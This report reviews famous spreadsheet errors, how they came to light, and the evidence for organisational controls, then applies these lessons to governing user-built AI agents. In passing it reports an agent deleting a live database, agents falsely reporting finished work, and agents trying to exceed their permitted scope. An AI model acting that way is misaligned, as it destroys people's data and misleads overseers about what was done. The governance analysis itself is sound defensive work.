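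The argument is plausible, and it fits the many harmless errors in Powell's workbooks. But the Conviviality error was about twenty times as large as Snyder County's, so comparing the two doesn't show whether size or circumstances explain the difference in harm. A proper test would need many similar errors that did no harm, and these seldom make the news.

### Who found the error, and how long it took

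A few well-known failures are described in enough detail to tell how the error came to light. A dash in the table marks a time that Thorne and Collins do not give.

| Failure | What went wrong | How it came to light | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto.com refund | Account number typed as the amount | Routine audit | 7 months |
| Edinburgh children's hospital | Wrong ventilation figures copied into a specification | Independent tests against national guidance | About 7 years |
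| Reinhart and Rogoff's study of public debt | An average that left out five countries | Other researchers obtained the spreadsheet | About 3 years |
| Sutter County school funding | A shifted row that added $80 million | The county noticed that it had too much money | – |
| Allfirst trading losses | Deliberate manipulation by a trader | Someone noticed that reconciliation had stopped | 4 years |

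In May 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com meant to refund A$100 to a customer in Melbourne. It sent A$10,474,143 because someone had typed an account number into the amount field, according to the court judgment quoted in Startup Daily (2022). Blockworks' *Crypto.com Sent User $6.6M Due to Excel Bungle, Court Hears* reports that a compliance officer told a court the first part of the mistake involved records kept in Excel.

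Fox Business' *Crypto firm erroneously sent woman $7 million+ 'refund'* reports, based on a court document, that the company discovered the error seven months later during a routine audit. Some of the money had already been moved elsewhere by the time the customer's account was frozen in February 2022. The payment was more than 100,000 times the intended refund, so anyone who compared the two figures would have seen the mistake at once, but Thorne and Collins conclude that nothing in the process compared them.

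The Edinburgh error lasted much longer, although many more people had a chance to catch it. Engineers planning a new children's hospital listed the ventilation requirements for every room in a spreadsheet called the environmental matrix. They were professionals in building design, not in software. The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2025) found that someone had made a mistake when copying information into the matrix, so it listed four air changes an hour for some critical care rooms instead of the ten that national guidance recommended.

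The mistake dated from 2012. According to the BBC's *Spreadsheet error led to Edinburgh hospital opening delay*, one of the three firms that bid to build the hospital submitted a version in 2013 with the correct figures. That firm did not win, and the team evaluating the bids did not notice the correction. The bidders also had no opportunity to ask the engineers whether the unusual figures were deliberate.

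In February 2019 an independent tester certified that the building was complete. But the criteria for completion required data showing that the ventilation complied with the environmental matrix, the spreadsheet that contained the mistake. The health board later hired another company to test the ventilation against the national guidance, and these tests revealed the problem. Audit Scotland records that the health secretary halted the move to the new site on 4 July 2019.

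The building opened in 2021 after £16 million of work, according to the BBC's *Sick Kids opening delayed by unclear NHS design*. Thorne and Collins say the error was in the spreadsheet for eight years, but 2012 to 2019 is about seven.

The two tests in 2019 gave different results largely because they used different standards. The first compared the building with the spreadsheet, so it could not reveal errors in the spreadsheet itself. The clerk's trial of twenty invoices has the same weakness.

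Finding the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's work required access to their spreadsheet. The two Harvard economists reported in 2010 that economic growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of a country's annual output, and governments cited the finding to justify austerity. When Herndon and colleagues obtained the spreadsheet, they found that the range in an averaging formula ended too early and left out five countries. Readers who saw only the published average could not have known which countries it covered. Herndon and colleagues also disputed other parts of the method, so the spreadsheet error was not the only reason to doubt the result.

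John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst bank, hid $691 million in losses for four years, partly by persuading a supervisor that nobody needed to reconcile his paperwork with other records. This was fraud, unlike the clerk's honest mistakes, but Rusnak evidently understood that reconciliation was the check most likely to expose him.

### Why the finder is often an outsider

In these cases, whoever found the error usually had information that the builder lacked or had not used. The hospital's testers had the national guidance, Herndon and colleagues had the full list of countries, and Sutter County knew roughly how much money it was due, so none of them needed to be better at spreadsheets than the builder.

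A public archive probably overstates how often outsiders find errors, because builders who find their own mistakes can correct them quietly. The managers interviewed by Caulkins and colleagues described errors coming to light in a wider range of ways, including the analyst's lucky find before the board meeting. Outsiders still found some of them. One public manager admitted that the first release of the annual budget always contained errors, and that unions and other groups helped correct them by scrutinising the budget for their own purposes. In a political dispute over another budget, opponents noticed that the subcategories did not quite add up to the total, and used this to discredit the whole analysis.

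These outsiders looked closely because they had something to gain. People who benefit from an error have less reason to report it. An error in an actuary's spreadsheet system reportedly led a South African pension fund to substantially overpay departing members over several years. Sutter County did return the extra $80 million, but the clerk's company can't count on every supplier to do the same, so its undiscovered errors will probably include more overpayments than underpayments.

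The delay in finding errors can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose the clerk's agent ignores 12 deposits a month, each worth $1,000. If the mistake is found after seven months, as at Crypto.com, the company will have overpaid $84,000. Halving the error rate would reduce that to $42,000, while finding the mistake after one month, without changing the error rate, would reduce it to $12,000. The company might recover some of the money, but probably more easily after one month than after seven.

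### How failures of user-built apps and agents come to light

The data exposures in vibe-coded apps were also found by outsiders, such as the security researchers at Red Access. The cases that Axios verified involved real company data. But the builders' occupations are unknown, so professional developers may have built some of the apps.

Outsiders can find this kind of failure because anyone can visit an app on the public web, but they can't see a wrong payment inside a company. The supplier, the clerk's colleagues and the company's auditors are the most likely to notice one, and each sees only part of what the agent does. In the legal department that Levy and Berger describe, nobody could say who would notice a failure.

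If an agent deletes a live database, as Replit's did, the people who depend on the data will soon find out. False reports of finished work, like those in the Era benchmark, are harder to catch because they give people a reason not to check. In a company, the unfinished work might stay hidden until a customer or supplier asked why nothing had happened.

An agent's connections can also make an error harder to trace. If an agent runs with the clerk's credentials, an auditor who found a wrong payment might assume the clerk had made a one-off mistake and correct only that payment, while the agent kept making the same mistake with other invoices.

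Public reports will therefore probably over-represent exposed data and conspicuous accidents relative to wrong results that look normal, much as the spreadsheet archive does. They will also lag behind the errors. Microsoft's figures show a fifteenfold increase in active agents in the year to March 2026, so at least 14 in 15 of the agents active that month had not been active a year earlier. If errors in these agents take as long to surface as those in the Edinburgh or Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheets, most will not come to light before 2028.

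## Which organisational controls reduced spreadsheet errors or harm?

Few organisational controls have good evidence to support them. In experiments, people made fewer errors after learning a structured way to design a spreadsheet. Written policies, financial-reporting law and government reviews may also have helped, but hardly anyone counted errors before and after introducing these controls. Reconciliation, which compares an output with an independently obtained figure, has exposed some very costly mistakes, though the evidence comes from individual cases.

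### How good is the evidence?

The best evidence for a control is an experiment in which people with the control made fewer errors, or found more, than people without it. A fall in errors or incidents after an organisation introduced the control is weaker evidence, because something else may have changed too. A single favourable case shows that a control can work, but not how often it does. Expert advice may be sound, but it doesn't measure a control's effect.

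Researchers have rarely measured the harm that spreadsheet errors cause, and even the experiments only count errors. In their 2008 review, Powell and colleagues listed as an open question whether in-house training or spreadsheet standards have any measurable effect on errors in organisations. The table gives the best evidence for each control except team inspection and warnings about failure rates, which Panko tested in experiments.

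| Control | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structured design and short written aids | Experiments, mostly with students | Fewer errors, but still many |
| Written policies | Surveys | Often missing or ignored; effect on errors unknown |
| Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Surveys and company disclosures | Revealed weak controls; effect on errors unknown |
| UK government rules for important models | Audits of compliance | Patchy compliance; effect on errors unknown |
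| Bank rules on model risk | Expert advice | A prominent failure in a model the bank had approved |
| Advice against releasing original workbooks | Later incidents | Breaches continued |
| Renaming genes that Excel turns into dates | The mechanism itself | Removes the cause for the renamed genes |
| Replacing a critical workbook | One case | Effect on errors unknown |
| Reconciliation | Several cases | Exposed large errors |
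| Skilled staff and a demanding culture | One firm | No errors in five workbooks |

### Structured design and training

*An Evaluation of a Structured Spreadsheet Development Methodology* (Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight, 2008) tested a method that borrows from software engineering. The builder first decides what results the spreadsheet should produce, then works backwards to the calculations and data that each result needs. The builder puts inputs, calculations and outputs on separate sheets and indents each formula to show which result it feeds.

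Twenty postgraduate students built a profit-and-loss account in their usual way and made an average of 3.6 errors. After a lesson on the method, they built it again and averaged 1.4. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because another 22 students who built the same spreadsheet twice without a lesson averaged 3.9 errors the first time and 3.8 the second. Among people on a short course, most of whom worked in industry, 12 who had not had the lesson averaged 3.3 errors, and 14 who had taken it averaged 1.2.

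The method also made errors easier to find. When 104 undergraduates looked for 12 planted errors, those with a conventional spreadsheet found 32.5% and those with a structured version found 71.7%. In another experiment with a different spreadsheet, the detection rate again more than doubled, from 22.8% to 52.4% for postgraduates and from 24.0% to 58.1% for people on the short course.

These effects are large, but the method's inventors also ran the tests. Their error counts include qualitative errors, meaning poor practices that don't yet produce a wrong number. A method that tells people where to put their inputs will prevent some of these almost by definition. The students also received all the formulas they needed, so the first experiment hardly tested whether the method prevents mistakes in reasoning. Rajalingham and colleagues wanted to run trials in businesses but could not get permission,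 partly because the trials would take time and client data was confidential.

Powell and colleagues describe two other studies that found smaller benefits. Janvrin and Morrison asked people to build a workbook with ten worksheets and 51 formulas linking them. Those who first drew a diagram of the data flows got 7% of the links wrong, and those who worked without a plan got 10% wrong. In a second experiment, the diagrams again reduced linking errors but made no difference to other kinds of error.

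Reducing the error rate per link from 10% to 7% is useful, but almost every such workbook would still contain an error. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 51 links right would rise from about 0.5% to 2.5%. Better design therefore reduces the number of errors, but someone still has to check for those that remain.

Kruck gave students short written advice on planning, keeping formulas simple or testing. A control group averaged 6.4 errors, while the groups given advice averaged between 4.2 and 4.6. An organisation could do the same at almost no cost, but it is unclear how long people would keep following the advice back at work.

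Training can also direct people's attention to the wrong things. Purser and Chadwick asked professionals and students to look for errors before and after teaching them a classification of error types. After the teaching, the participants found more qualitative errors but fewer of the errors that produced a wrong number. A course that focuses mostly on tidy layout might have the same effect.

Bad spreadsheet design caused serious harm in 2023, when a recruitment office combined trainee anaesthetists' interview scores in a workbook with no template and missing labels. According to Thorne and Collins, errors in combining the scores made every candidate in Wales come out as "unappointable". A standard template might have prevented this, but the case doesn't show how often templates prevent errors elsewhere.

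### Written policies

*Automating Spreadsheet Discovery & Risk Assessment* (2008) reports a poll of finance and internal audit executives in which 83% called proper spreadsheet controls very important, but only 8% thought most organisations had adequate ones.

People also don't always follow the policies their organisation has. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) cites a 1992 survey by Galletta and Hufnagel of 107 executives in charge of information systems. Of these executives, 15% said their company had rules for auditing software that users had built, and another 34% said it had guidelines. Where these existed, the executives reported full compliance only 10% of the time, and said that people ignored them completely 41% of the time. If the 10% refers to companies, only about one company in twenty had audit rules or guidelines that people fully followed.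 The executives could report only on the software they knew about, so actual compliance was probably lower.

Spreadsheet standards can't change the behaviour of employees who don't know about them, and more recent surveys suggest that many don't. In *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019), 29 of 38 university staff did not know whether their institution had standards for building spreadsheets. Five said there were none, three mentioned informal guidelines, and one reported formal written ones. *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022) reported similar results at an organisation in Malawi, where over 80% of staff did not understand the idea of spreadsheet standards and over 95% said that people did not follow them. Each survey covered a single organisation, so the percentages don't apply to employers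 in general.

Some builders take precautions even without a policy. *Leveraging User Profile and Behaviour to Design Practical Spreadsheet Controls* (2011) looked for three simple safeguards in key spreadsheets at two listed companies, neither of which had a policy: data validity checks, clear labels and placement, and visible constants. Each company had at least two spreadsheets with each safeguard, but only two spreadsheets had all three and five had none. A policy might make these precautions more consistent.

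None of these surveys compares error rates in organisations with and without a policy, so whether policies reduce errors is still unknown. Rittweger and Langan also mention a favourable account of a policy at AIB Capital Markets, part of the Irish bank that owned Allfirst when its trader hid his losses. According to that account, user-built software can be a valuable asset with proper controls. This is a single case, and Rittweger and Langan give no error counts from it.

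### What Sarbanes-Oxley demanded of spreadsheets

The US Congress gave companies a much stronger reason to control spreadsheets when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires senior officers of listed companies to assess whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. An outside auditor then had to evaluate that assessment. The auditing standard covered all information technology used in financial reporting, so it applied to spreadsheets.

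*Sarbanes-Oxley*, the paper on spreadsheets and the Act, explains that officers could not call their controls effective if there was even one material weakness. A material weakness meant more than a remote chance that the controls would miss a misstatement large enough to matter to investors. The usual threshold was an error of 5% in revenue. The paper argues that a company could hardly meet this standard if it relied on spreadsheets that nobody had properly tested.

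Companies had little guidance on applying the test. The control framework most of them adopted dated from 1994 and contained two brief paragraphs on end-user computing, neither of which mentioned spreadsheets. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers provided some guidance in 2004. It advised companies to list the spreadsheets they used in financial reporting, assess the risk of each, decide what controls it needed, compare these with the existing controls and fix any gaps. Its suggested controls included passwords, locked formulas, formal approval of changes and inspection by someone other than the developer.

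*Sarbanes-Oxley* criticises PricewaterhouseCoopers for putting complexity first in its list of risk factors, size further down and testing last. Complex programs have up to about four times as many errors per line as simple ones, but spreadsheets vary in length by much more. For example, 1,000 simple formulas with an error rate of 1% would contain ten errors, while 100 complex formulas with a rate of 4% would contain four. A company that checked only its most complex spreadsheets could therefore miss most of its errors.

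There is little sign that the Act led to thorough testing. In a 2005 webcast poll of about 800 finance professionals, 88% said their company used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, but only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. Even the 16% figure probably overstates testing, because *Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that most people use "testing" to mean just looking a spreadsheet over.

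In *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011) later surveyed people at 38 listed companies, mostly internal auditors, and found that many controls were still missing. Of the 24 who answered a question about policy, 21 said their company had none specific to spreadsheets. Eighteen of 23 companies used at least as many spreadsheets in financial reporting as before the Act.

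Companies used some controls much more than others. Most (87%) backed up their critical spreadsheets, which protects against losing a file but does not remove its errors. Only 39% had a documented procedure for testing the accuracy of changes, and 26% had one for tracking them. Seven of 23 respondents said their reviewers had little or no experience of the spreadsheet's subject. Such reviewers are unlikely to notice an omission, such as a missing cost. The sample was small and self-selected, but companies that volunteer for a survey on spreadsheet controls are probably more careful than most.

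The Act did make some weaknesses public, which gave the companies a strong reason to fix them. Coster and colleagues cite a count of 113 annual reports, from 77 companies, that disclosed a material weakness in spreadsheet controls between 2004 and mid-2008. One of the companies was Design Within Reach, a furniture retailer, which had not properly restricted who could open its spreadsheets or change their formulas.

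But 77 is very few out of a database of more than 20,000 public companies, even though not all of them had to comply with Section 404 at the time. Field audits find errors in most spreadsheets, so it is more likely that auditors rarely looked closely than that nearly all of these companies had good controls. *Sarbanes-Oxley* had predicted that most companies and auditors would make vague statements about spreadsheets or ignore them. No study seems to have measured spreadsheet errors before and after the Act, so its effect on them is unknown.

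### The rail franchise and UK government models

The British government began a similar effort after an expensive failure. In October 2012 the competition for a £9 billion franchise to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed because the Department for Transport had made errors in modelling the bids. Thorne and Collins report that the department's model mishandled inflation, passenger numbers and the guarantees it required from bidders. Government Business' *Making savings through smart forecasting* puts the unforeseen cost to the department at £54 million, while press reports at the time suggested the total could reach £300 million.

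Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the senior civil servant at the Treasury, then led a review of how departments check their models. It identified 484 business-critical models and made eight recommendations. The National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023) lists the criteria for a business-critical model: whether it drives essential funding decisions, whether the business plan depends on it, and whether an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. This is a sensible way to choose what to check because it is based on the consequences of an error rather than how complicated the model looks. Not all these models are spreadsheets, but the government says spreadsheets and proprietary software were its main analytical tools in 2015, when it published the first edition of the Aqua Book, its guidance on model quality.

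A government working group later found that every department had made progress. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, was less positive in *Financial modelling in government* (2022). Departments now had 962 business-critical models on their registers, but they used at least six definitions of "business-critical". Nine of 17 departments had published a register since the review, and only four of these registers had been updated since January 2017. The public could find no information on 45 of 75 sampled models. The auditors could not identify any single body responsible for checking that departments followed the guidance.

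The most serious gap was in independent review, which the Aqua Book calls for. In the 12 models the auditors studied closely, a second analyst had often checked the work but was usually on the same team as the first. In a separate audit of one department's accounts for 2020–21, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected the errors before publishing the accounts.

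The case is good evidence for independent audit, which caught two very large errors in time. It is weaker evidence against the Macpherson reforms, because they may have prevented other errors that nobody counted. The rise from 484 models to 962 is also hard to interpret, because departments may have built more models or only become better at listing them.

The UK government has continued to add guidance. Its *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) says departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, and *The AQuA Book* (2025) extends the advice to machine learning and AI. The Ministry of Defence is among the departments that have kept their lists up to date. But a list of models would probably not have protected the Afghan applicants whose details the ministry exposed in 2022, because the spreadsheet that held those details was not a model.

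### Bank rules and the London Whale

Banks have had formal rules on models for longer than most organisations, and one of the best-known spreadsheet errors happened under them. In April 2011 US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the harm that can result from a wrong or misused model. The next year JPMorgan lost billions of dollars on the "London Whale" trades, made by its London office. A spreadsheet model had understated the risk of these trades because it divided by the sum of some figures instead of their average. With two figures, this error halves the result.

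JPMorgan had approved the model. According to Thorne and Collins, the bank's own inquiry found that the approval took place under pressure, that staff kept the model running by copying and pasting data by hand, and that the model had too few resources. The case shows that a company can complete a model review without anyone finding a basic mistake in a formula. The approval may also have given people more confidence in the result than it deserved. One failure can't show that model reviews are useless, since nobody reports the errors they catch.

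US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The bulletin also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing.

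Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a spreadsheet like JPMorgan's would still count as a model because it estimated financial risk. A spreadsheet that adds up invoices would not, even if a wrong sum would lose the bank a great deal of money. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. The Federal Reserve describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

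Britain's rules cover some of what the American ones exclude. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. According to Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*, these banks must also consider complex fixed-rule calculations that materially affect business decisions, even if they don't count as models. Since April 2026, the regulator has also expected these banks to assess their stress-test models, which estimate losses in a crisis, against the same guidance.

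Both sets of rules draw on what supervisors have learned from examining banks, so they are well-informed expert advice. But neither regulator's announcement includes figures on whether banks made fewer model errors under the earlier rules.

### Advice on releasing spreadsheets

A spreadsheet can cause harm even if its numbers are right. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff, which were in one tab of a workbook it released in answer to a freedom-of-information request. The danger was already known from a case described by Thorne and Collins, in which a hospital trust in Blackpool published thousands of employees' personal details in 2016, in hidden data stored with a summary table. The file stayed online for ten months and cost the trust a £185,000 penalty.

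In September 2023 (not November, as Thorne and Collins state), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued urgent advice in response to the police breach and others that summer. Its *Advisory note to public authorities* (2023) told them to stop uploading original workbooks to online request platforms and to convert spreadsheets into simpler formats such as CSV, a plain-text table. It also recommended continual staff training and avoiding spreadsheets with hundreds or thousands of rows. In December, the UK government's *Freedom of Information Guidance* (2023) warned central departments that improperly redacted spreadsheets could lead to legal claims and investigations.

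Similar breaches followed. South Gloucestershire Council published a workbook whose hidden sheets contained the personal details of 625 people who had commented on a planning application. Royal Cornwall Hospitals released a spreadsheet with three years of staff sickness records underneath the visible figures. Barking and Dagenham Council disclosed about 6,500 lines of data on people in homeless accommodation.

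These cases show that advice did not stop the breaches, but there might have been more without it. Nobody knows how many spreadsheets public bodies released before and after September 2023, or how many staff converted a file because of the warning. Thorne and Collins also searched more thoroughly for recent incidents than for older ones.

This kind of control is weak because somebody has to remember it every time. The ICO has since replaced its note with fuller guidance. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner's Office issues guidance on disclosing documents securely* quotes the regulator as hoping to make checking documents for hidden data "second nature", which still depends on people's habits. Thorne and Collins recommend that organisations build restrictions on releasing original workbooks into the process itself. For example, a publishing system could block Excel files so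 that employees could not upload one by mistake.

Converting workbooks to CSV would solve only part of the problem. Saving a worksheet as a CSV file leaves out the workbook's other sheets and the hidden copy of the data behind its pivot tables, but Excel still exports the sheet's own hidden rows. Those rows are visible in the new file, so someone has to check it before publishing.

### Changing names and replacing workbooks

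Geneticists solved one spreadsheet problem by changing the data. Excel automatically turned gene names such as SEPT1 into dates, and a 2016 analysis of 35,175 Excel files published with research papers found corrupted names throughout the literature. In 2020 the body that names human genes renamed some of them so that Excel would not convert them. Thorne and Collins remark that this was easier than removing the spreadsheet default from scientific practice.

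Unlike a warning, the change protects researchers who have never heard of the problem, provided they use the new names. It can't repair files already published.

Later counts don't yet show how much difference the renaming made. Thorne and Collins cite a follow-up by Abeysooriya and colleagues, *Gene name errors: lessons not learned*, which found that the errors were still appearing. They call it a 2023 study, but their reference dates it to July 2021, so most of the papers it examined must have been written before the new names could have spread. It is better evidence that publicity after 2016 did not solve the problem than that the renaming failed. A fair test of the renaming would count errors in papers based on analysis done well after 2020.

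An organisation can also stop using a spreadsheet for an important job. In 2025 the Williams Formula One team retired a 20,000-cell Excel workbook that it had used to manage the building of its cars, and replaced it with purpose-built systems. The workbook's limits had contributed to operational problems. Thorne and Collins contrast this case favourably with the failures in their archive because Williams acted before the workbook caused a public disaster.

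The decision was probably sensible, but the case doesn't include a count of errors before and after. New software also contains errors, and professional programmers remove most of theirs by testing, so replacing a workbook is likely to reduce errors only if the organisation tests the replacement properly. Replacing a workbook also takes money and engineers, which most small office tasks will never get.

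### Reconciliation

The controls above are mostly meant to prevent errors. Auditors call these preventive controls and distinguish them from detective controls, which find errors that have already happened. *Sarbanes-Oxley* gives the example of a cinema where one employee sells tickets and another collects them. At the end of the day, the manager compares the number of tickets sold with the number collected. Because the two numbers should agree, the manager can detect a mistake without knowing how it happened.

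Reconciliation works the same way, and it helps against errors nobody anticipated. Thorne and Collins argue that it doesn't require builders to be more careful or skilled, because it assumes an error may already have happened. In the 2024 general election, a spreadsheet fault in the London constituency of Putney led officials to announce a result missing 6,558 votes. Comparing the announced total with the number of ballot papers would have revealed the gap.

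The evidence consists of such cases, many of them failures where reconciliation would have helped but nobody did it. Choosing the right comparison beforehand is harder than seeing afterwards which one would have exposed an error. No experiment appears to have measured what share of spreadsheet errors reconciliation catches. Reconciliation is still fairly common. In the survey by Coster and colleagues, 19 of 31 companies had documented procedures for checking that data going into and out of their spreadsheets was complete and accurate.

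Reconciliation fails if both figures come from the same source. John Rusnak, a trader at Allfirst bank, entered pairs of false trades that cancelled each other out, then persuaded staff that they needn't confirm them because no cash changed hands. Staff were also supposed to use independent data to calculate how much each trader could lose, but Rusnak persuaded them to take the figures from his own computer, where he had altered them.

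In a similar case in 1999, workers at British Nuclear Fuels' Sellafield plant faked safety records for fuel pellets by copying finished inspection spreadsheets and changing the batch numbers. Each spreadsheet looked normal by itself, and an inspector uncovered the fraud only by noticing that the data for successive batches were suspiciously alike. The company paid some £40 million in compensation.

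The level of detail in the comparison also matters. In the invoice example, the accounts clerk forgot about deposits, which led to 12 overpayments a month of $1,000 each. If the 400 monthly invoices averaged $5,000, total payments would be about $2 million and the overpayments would be 0.6% of that. A finance manager who compared the total with the budget and accepted differences of up to 1% would not notice the error. If the manager compared the payments with each supplier's statement, every missing deposit would show up as a $1,000 difference. That comparison would still not reveal a payment for goods that never arrived.

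### The firm with no errors

The consulting firm whose five workbooks contained no errors had the best result in any of the audits. Powell and colleagues raised only five questions about the workbooks, and the firm's developers had a good answer to each. The researchers described the workbooks as easy to understand and "works of art".

Luck is unlikely to explain why all five of the firm's workbooks were free of errors. At the other four organisations in the study, four of the 20 workbooks were error-free. If each of the firm's workbooks had also had a 20% chance of being error-free, the chance of all five being so would have been about 1 in 3,000. But the volunteers may have submitted their best work, so the firm's other spreadsheets may not have been as good. Being a consulting company was not enough to prevent errors, since all five workbooks from the other consulting company in the study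 contained some, although most still gave correct results.

It is harder to say what the firm did right. Its careful design fits the experiments in which planning reduced errors, but Powell and colleagues mention no rule that another company could copy. With only one such firm, we also cannot separate the effect of good design from that of hiring very capable people.

When asked what kept them from building better spreadsheets, developers in Powell and colleagues' study most often cited time pressure. Many also said that their spreadsheets had grown without a plan or that the requirements kept changing. These are the developers' own explanations, but the one about time pressure is consistent with Swain and Guttman's estimates of how much stress raises error rates. Allowing more time for important spreadsheets may therefore reduce errors more than another written policy would, though nobody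 seems to have compared the two.

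## Which of those controls can work for user-built agents?

Most spreadsheet controls have a version for agents, and some should be easier to enforce. Anyone can copy and change a workbook, but a user-built agent usually runs on a platform that the company's administrators manage. They can block a risky setting for everyone at once, which helps against open access and excessive permissions. A wrong rule in the builder's instructions is harder to catch, and reconciliation is still the best protection against it. These judgements are based on how the controls work and on evidence from spreadsheets, because nobody appears to have measured whether any control reduces errors in user-built agents.

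### Registers, owners and retirement dates

A register lists a company's agents and who is responsible for each. In the legal department that Levy and Berger describe, a register would have shown whom to alert. Microsoft advises companies to record each agent's owner, purpose, platform and access. In slides from April 2026, Microsoft (2026) requires its own register to show also who changed an agent, when and how.

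Registration takes the builder almost no effort if the platform does it automatically. Microsoft sells a product for this, Agent 365, which it released in May 2026 at $15 per user per month. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), Microsoft uses it to track hundreds of thousands of its own agents and to find duplicates, unused agents and agents without an owner.

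An automatic register misses agents on platforms it isn't connected to. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half must therefore have been in both groups. The two answers may not conflict, since a company that looks properly will find more agents. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

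A retirement date keeps an agent from running long after its purpose has ended or its builder has left. Microsoft deletes personal agents when their owners leave, and it generally requires every agent to have two owners. Agent 365 can also expire inactive agents, according to Microsoft's *Implement governance across the agent lifecycle*. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

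An inactivity rule would never affect the accounts clerk's agent, which runs every day. It might also catch the wrong agents. One of Microsoft's searches treats an agent as dormant after 30 days without use, which would include one that runs only at the end of each quarter. A better rule for the clerk's agent would stop it on a fixed date each year unless its owners confirm that the instructions are still right. Checking the instructions might take an hour, though a busy clerk could confirm them without reading them. Deletion is also risky, because invoices would go unpaid if the clerk left and the agent was deleted before anyone took over.

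### Reviewing the riskiest agents

Large companies can't examine every agent by hand. At two hours each, 200,000 agents would take 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of one person's working time. Microsoft therefore sorts agents into four colour-coded categories. It approves green agents automatically, lets people use yellow ones during the review, holds amber ones until a reviewer approves them, and requires a special exception for red ones. It assesses how sensitive the data is, whose permissions the agent uses, and whether the agent can change records or only read them.

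Builders of simple agents hardly notice this system. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes the company's rules in more detail. Agents that only retrieve information need no review. Builders can share a Copilot Studio agent with up to ten people, but publishing it more widely requires reviews of security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, much like those for professionally built software.

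It is unclear how these rules would treat the clerk. One passage limits less technical employees to tools that only retrieve information, but another lists the full version of Copilot Studio, which can carry out tasks, as open to all roles. The guide also calls for the full review when an agent is published widely, but the clerk's agent could make hundreds of wrong payments even if the clerk never shared it.

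Even a full review might miss the forgotten deposits. None of the listed reviews checks whether the business rules are right, and a security specialist has no reason to know which suppliers have already received money. For an agent that makes payments, a review should therefore include someone who knows the accounts but did not build the agent.

The research firm Gartner (2026) argues that applying the same rules to every agent leads to failures. It predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after an incident. This forecast does not measure whether scaled review works better.

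### Settings that builders can't change

Microsoft's list of ten common misconfigurations includes suggested remedies. Administrators can enforce some of them for everyone, while others are only warnings or advice to the builder. The table gives seven examples.

| Problem | What administrators can enforce | What the builder sees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shared with the whole company | A maximum number of recipients | A warning |
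| No login | A ban on agents without a login | A warning while building and again at publication |
| Agent runs with its builder's credentials | A restriction on this setting | A warning |
| Direct requests to web addresses | A policy that keeps them out of agents in real use | Advice in a welcome message |
| E-mails that could carry data outside | A block on the e-mail connection or on certain actions | – |
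| Passwords written into the agent | Checks before the agent goes into use | Advice in a welcome message |
| Missing instructions | Software that blocks some misuse while the agent runs | Advice and training |

An enforced limit protects the company even when a builder ignores every warning, as long as an administrator has turned the limit on. Advice alone did not stop public bodies from releasing workbooks with hidden data. The drawback is that builders with a legitimate reason to exceed a limit must ask for an exception and wait.

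Central limits work best where nearly every agent needs the same setting. A platform can check whether an agent requires a login, but it can't detect that otherwise clear instructions leave out deposits. Microsoft says its guardrails prevent most violations of its policies, but it gives no figures for this or for how many agents had each misconfiguration before and after it introduced a remedy.

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio agents also can't change their own logic unless someone republishes them, and administrators can disable an agent immediately. These controls limit what an attacker can do with a hidden instruction, but they don't prevent drift.

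Narrow access rights limit the damage from mistakes that get past the other controls. The clerk's agent has to read invoices and orders and schedule payments, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change their bank details. The IT department would normally restrict the agent by giving it its own account, which means more waiting for the clerk. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 36% of surveyed organisations give agents their own identity, 43% use shared accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. Some organisations use more than one method.

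Shared accounts make it hard to restrict one agent without affecting others, or to work out which agent made a payment. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere they operated. Even a well-restricted agent can schedule a wrong payment if it is allowed to schedule payments.

### Approval for a few actions

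People tend to stop reading approval requests when they see too many, so a company should save them for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If the clerk's company required approval only for payments above $20,000, and 5% of invoices were that large, somebody would read 20 requests a month instead of 400. The company could also require approval for any change to a supplier's bank details, since money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover.

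Many organisations already work this way. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 53% let agents do low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier ones, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% let agents work fully autonomously. When an agent tried to exceed its permitted scope, 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry, but only 11% blocked the action automatically. A log entry can help an auditor later, but it doesn't stop a payment from going out.

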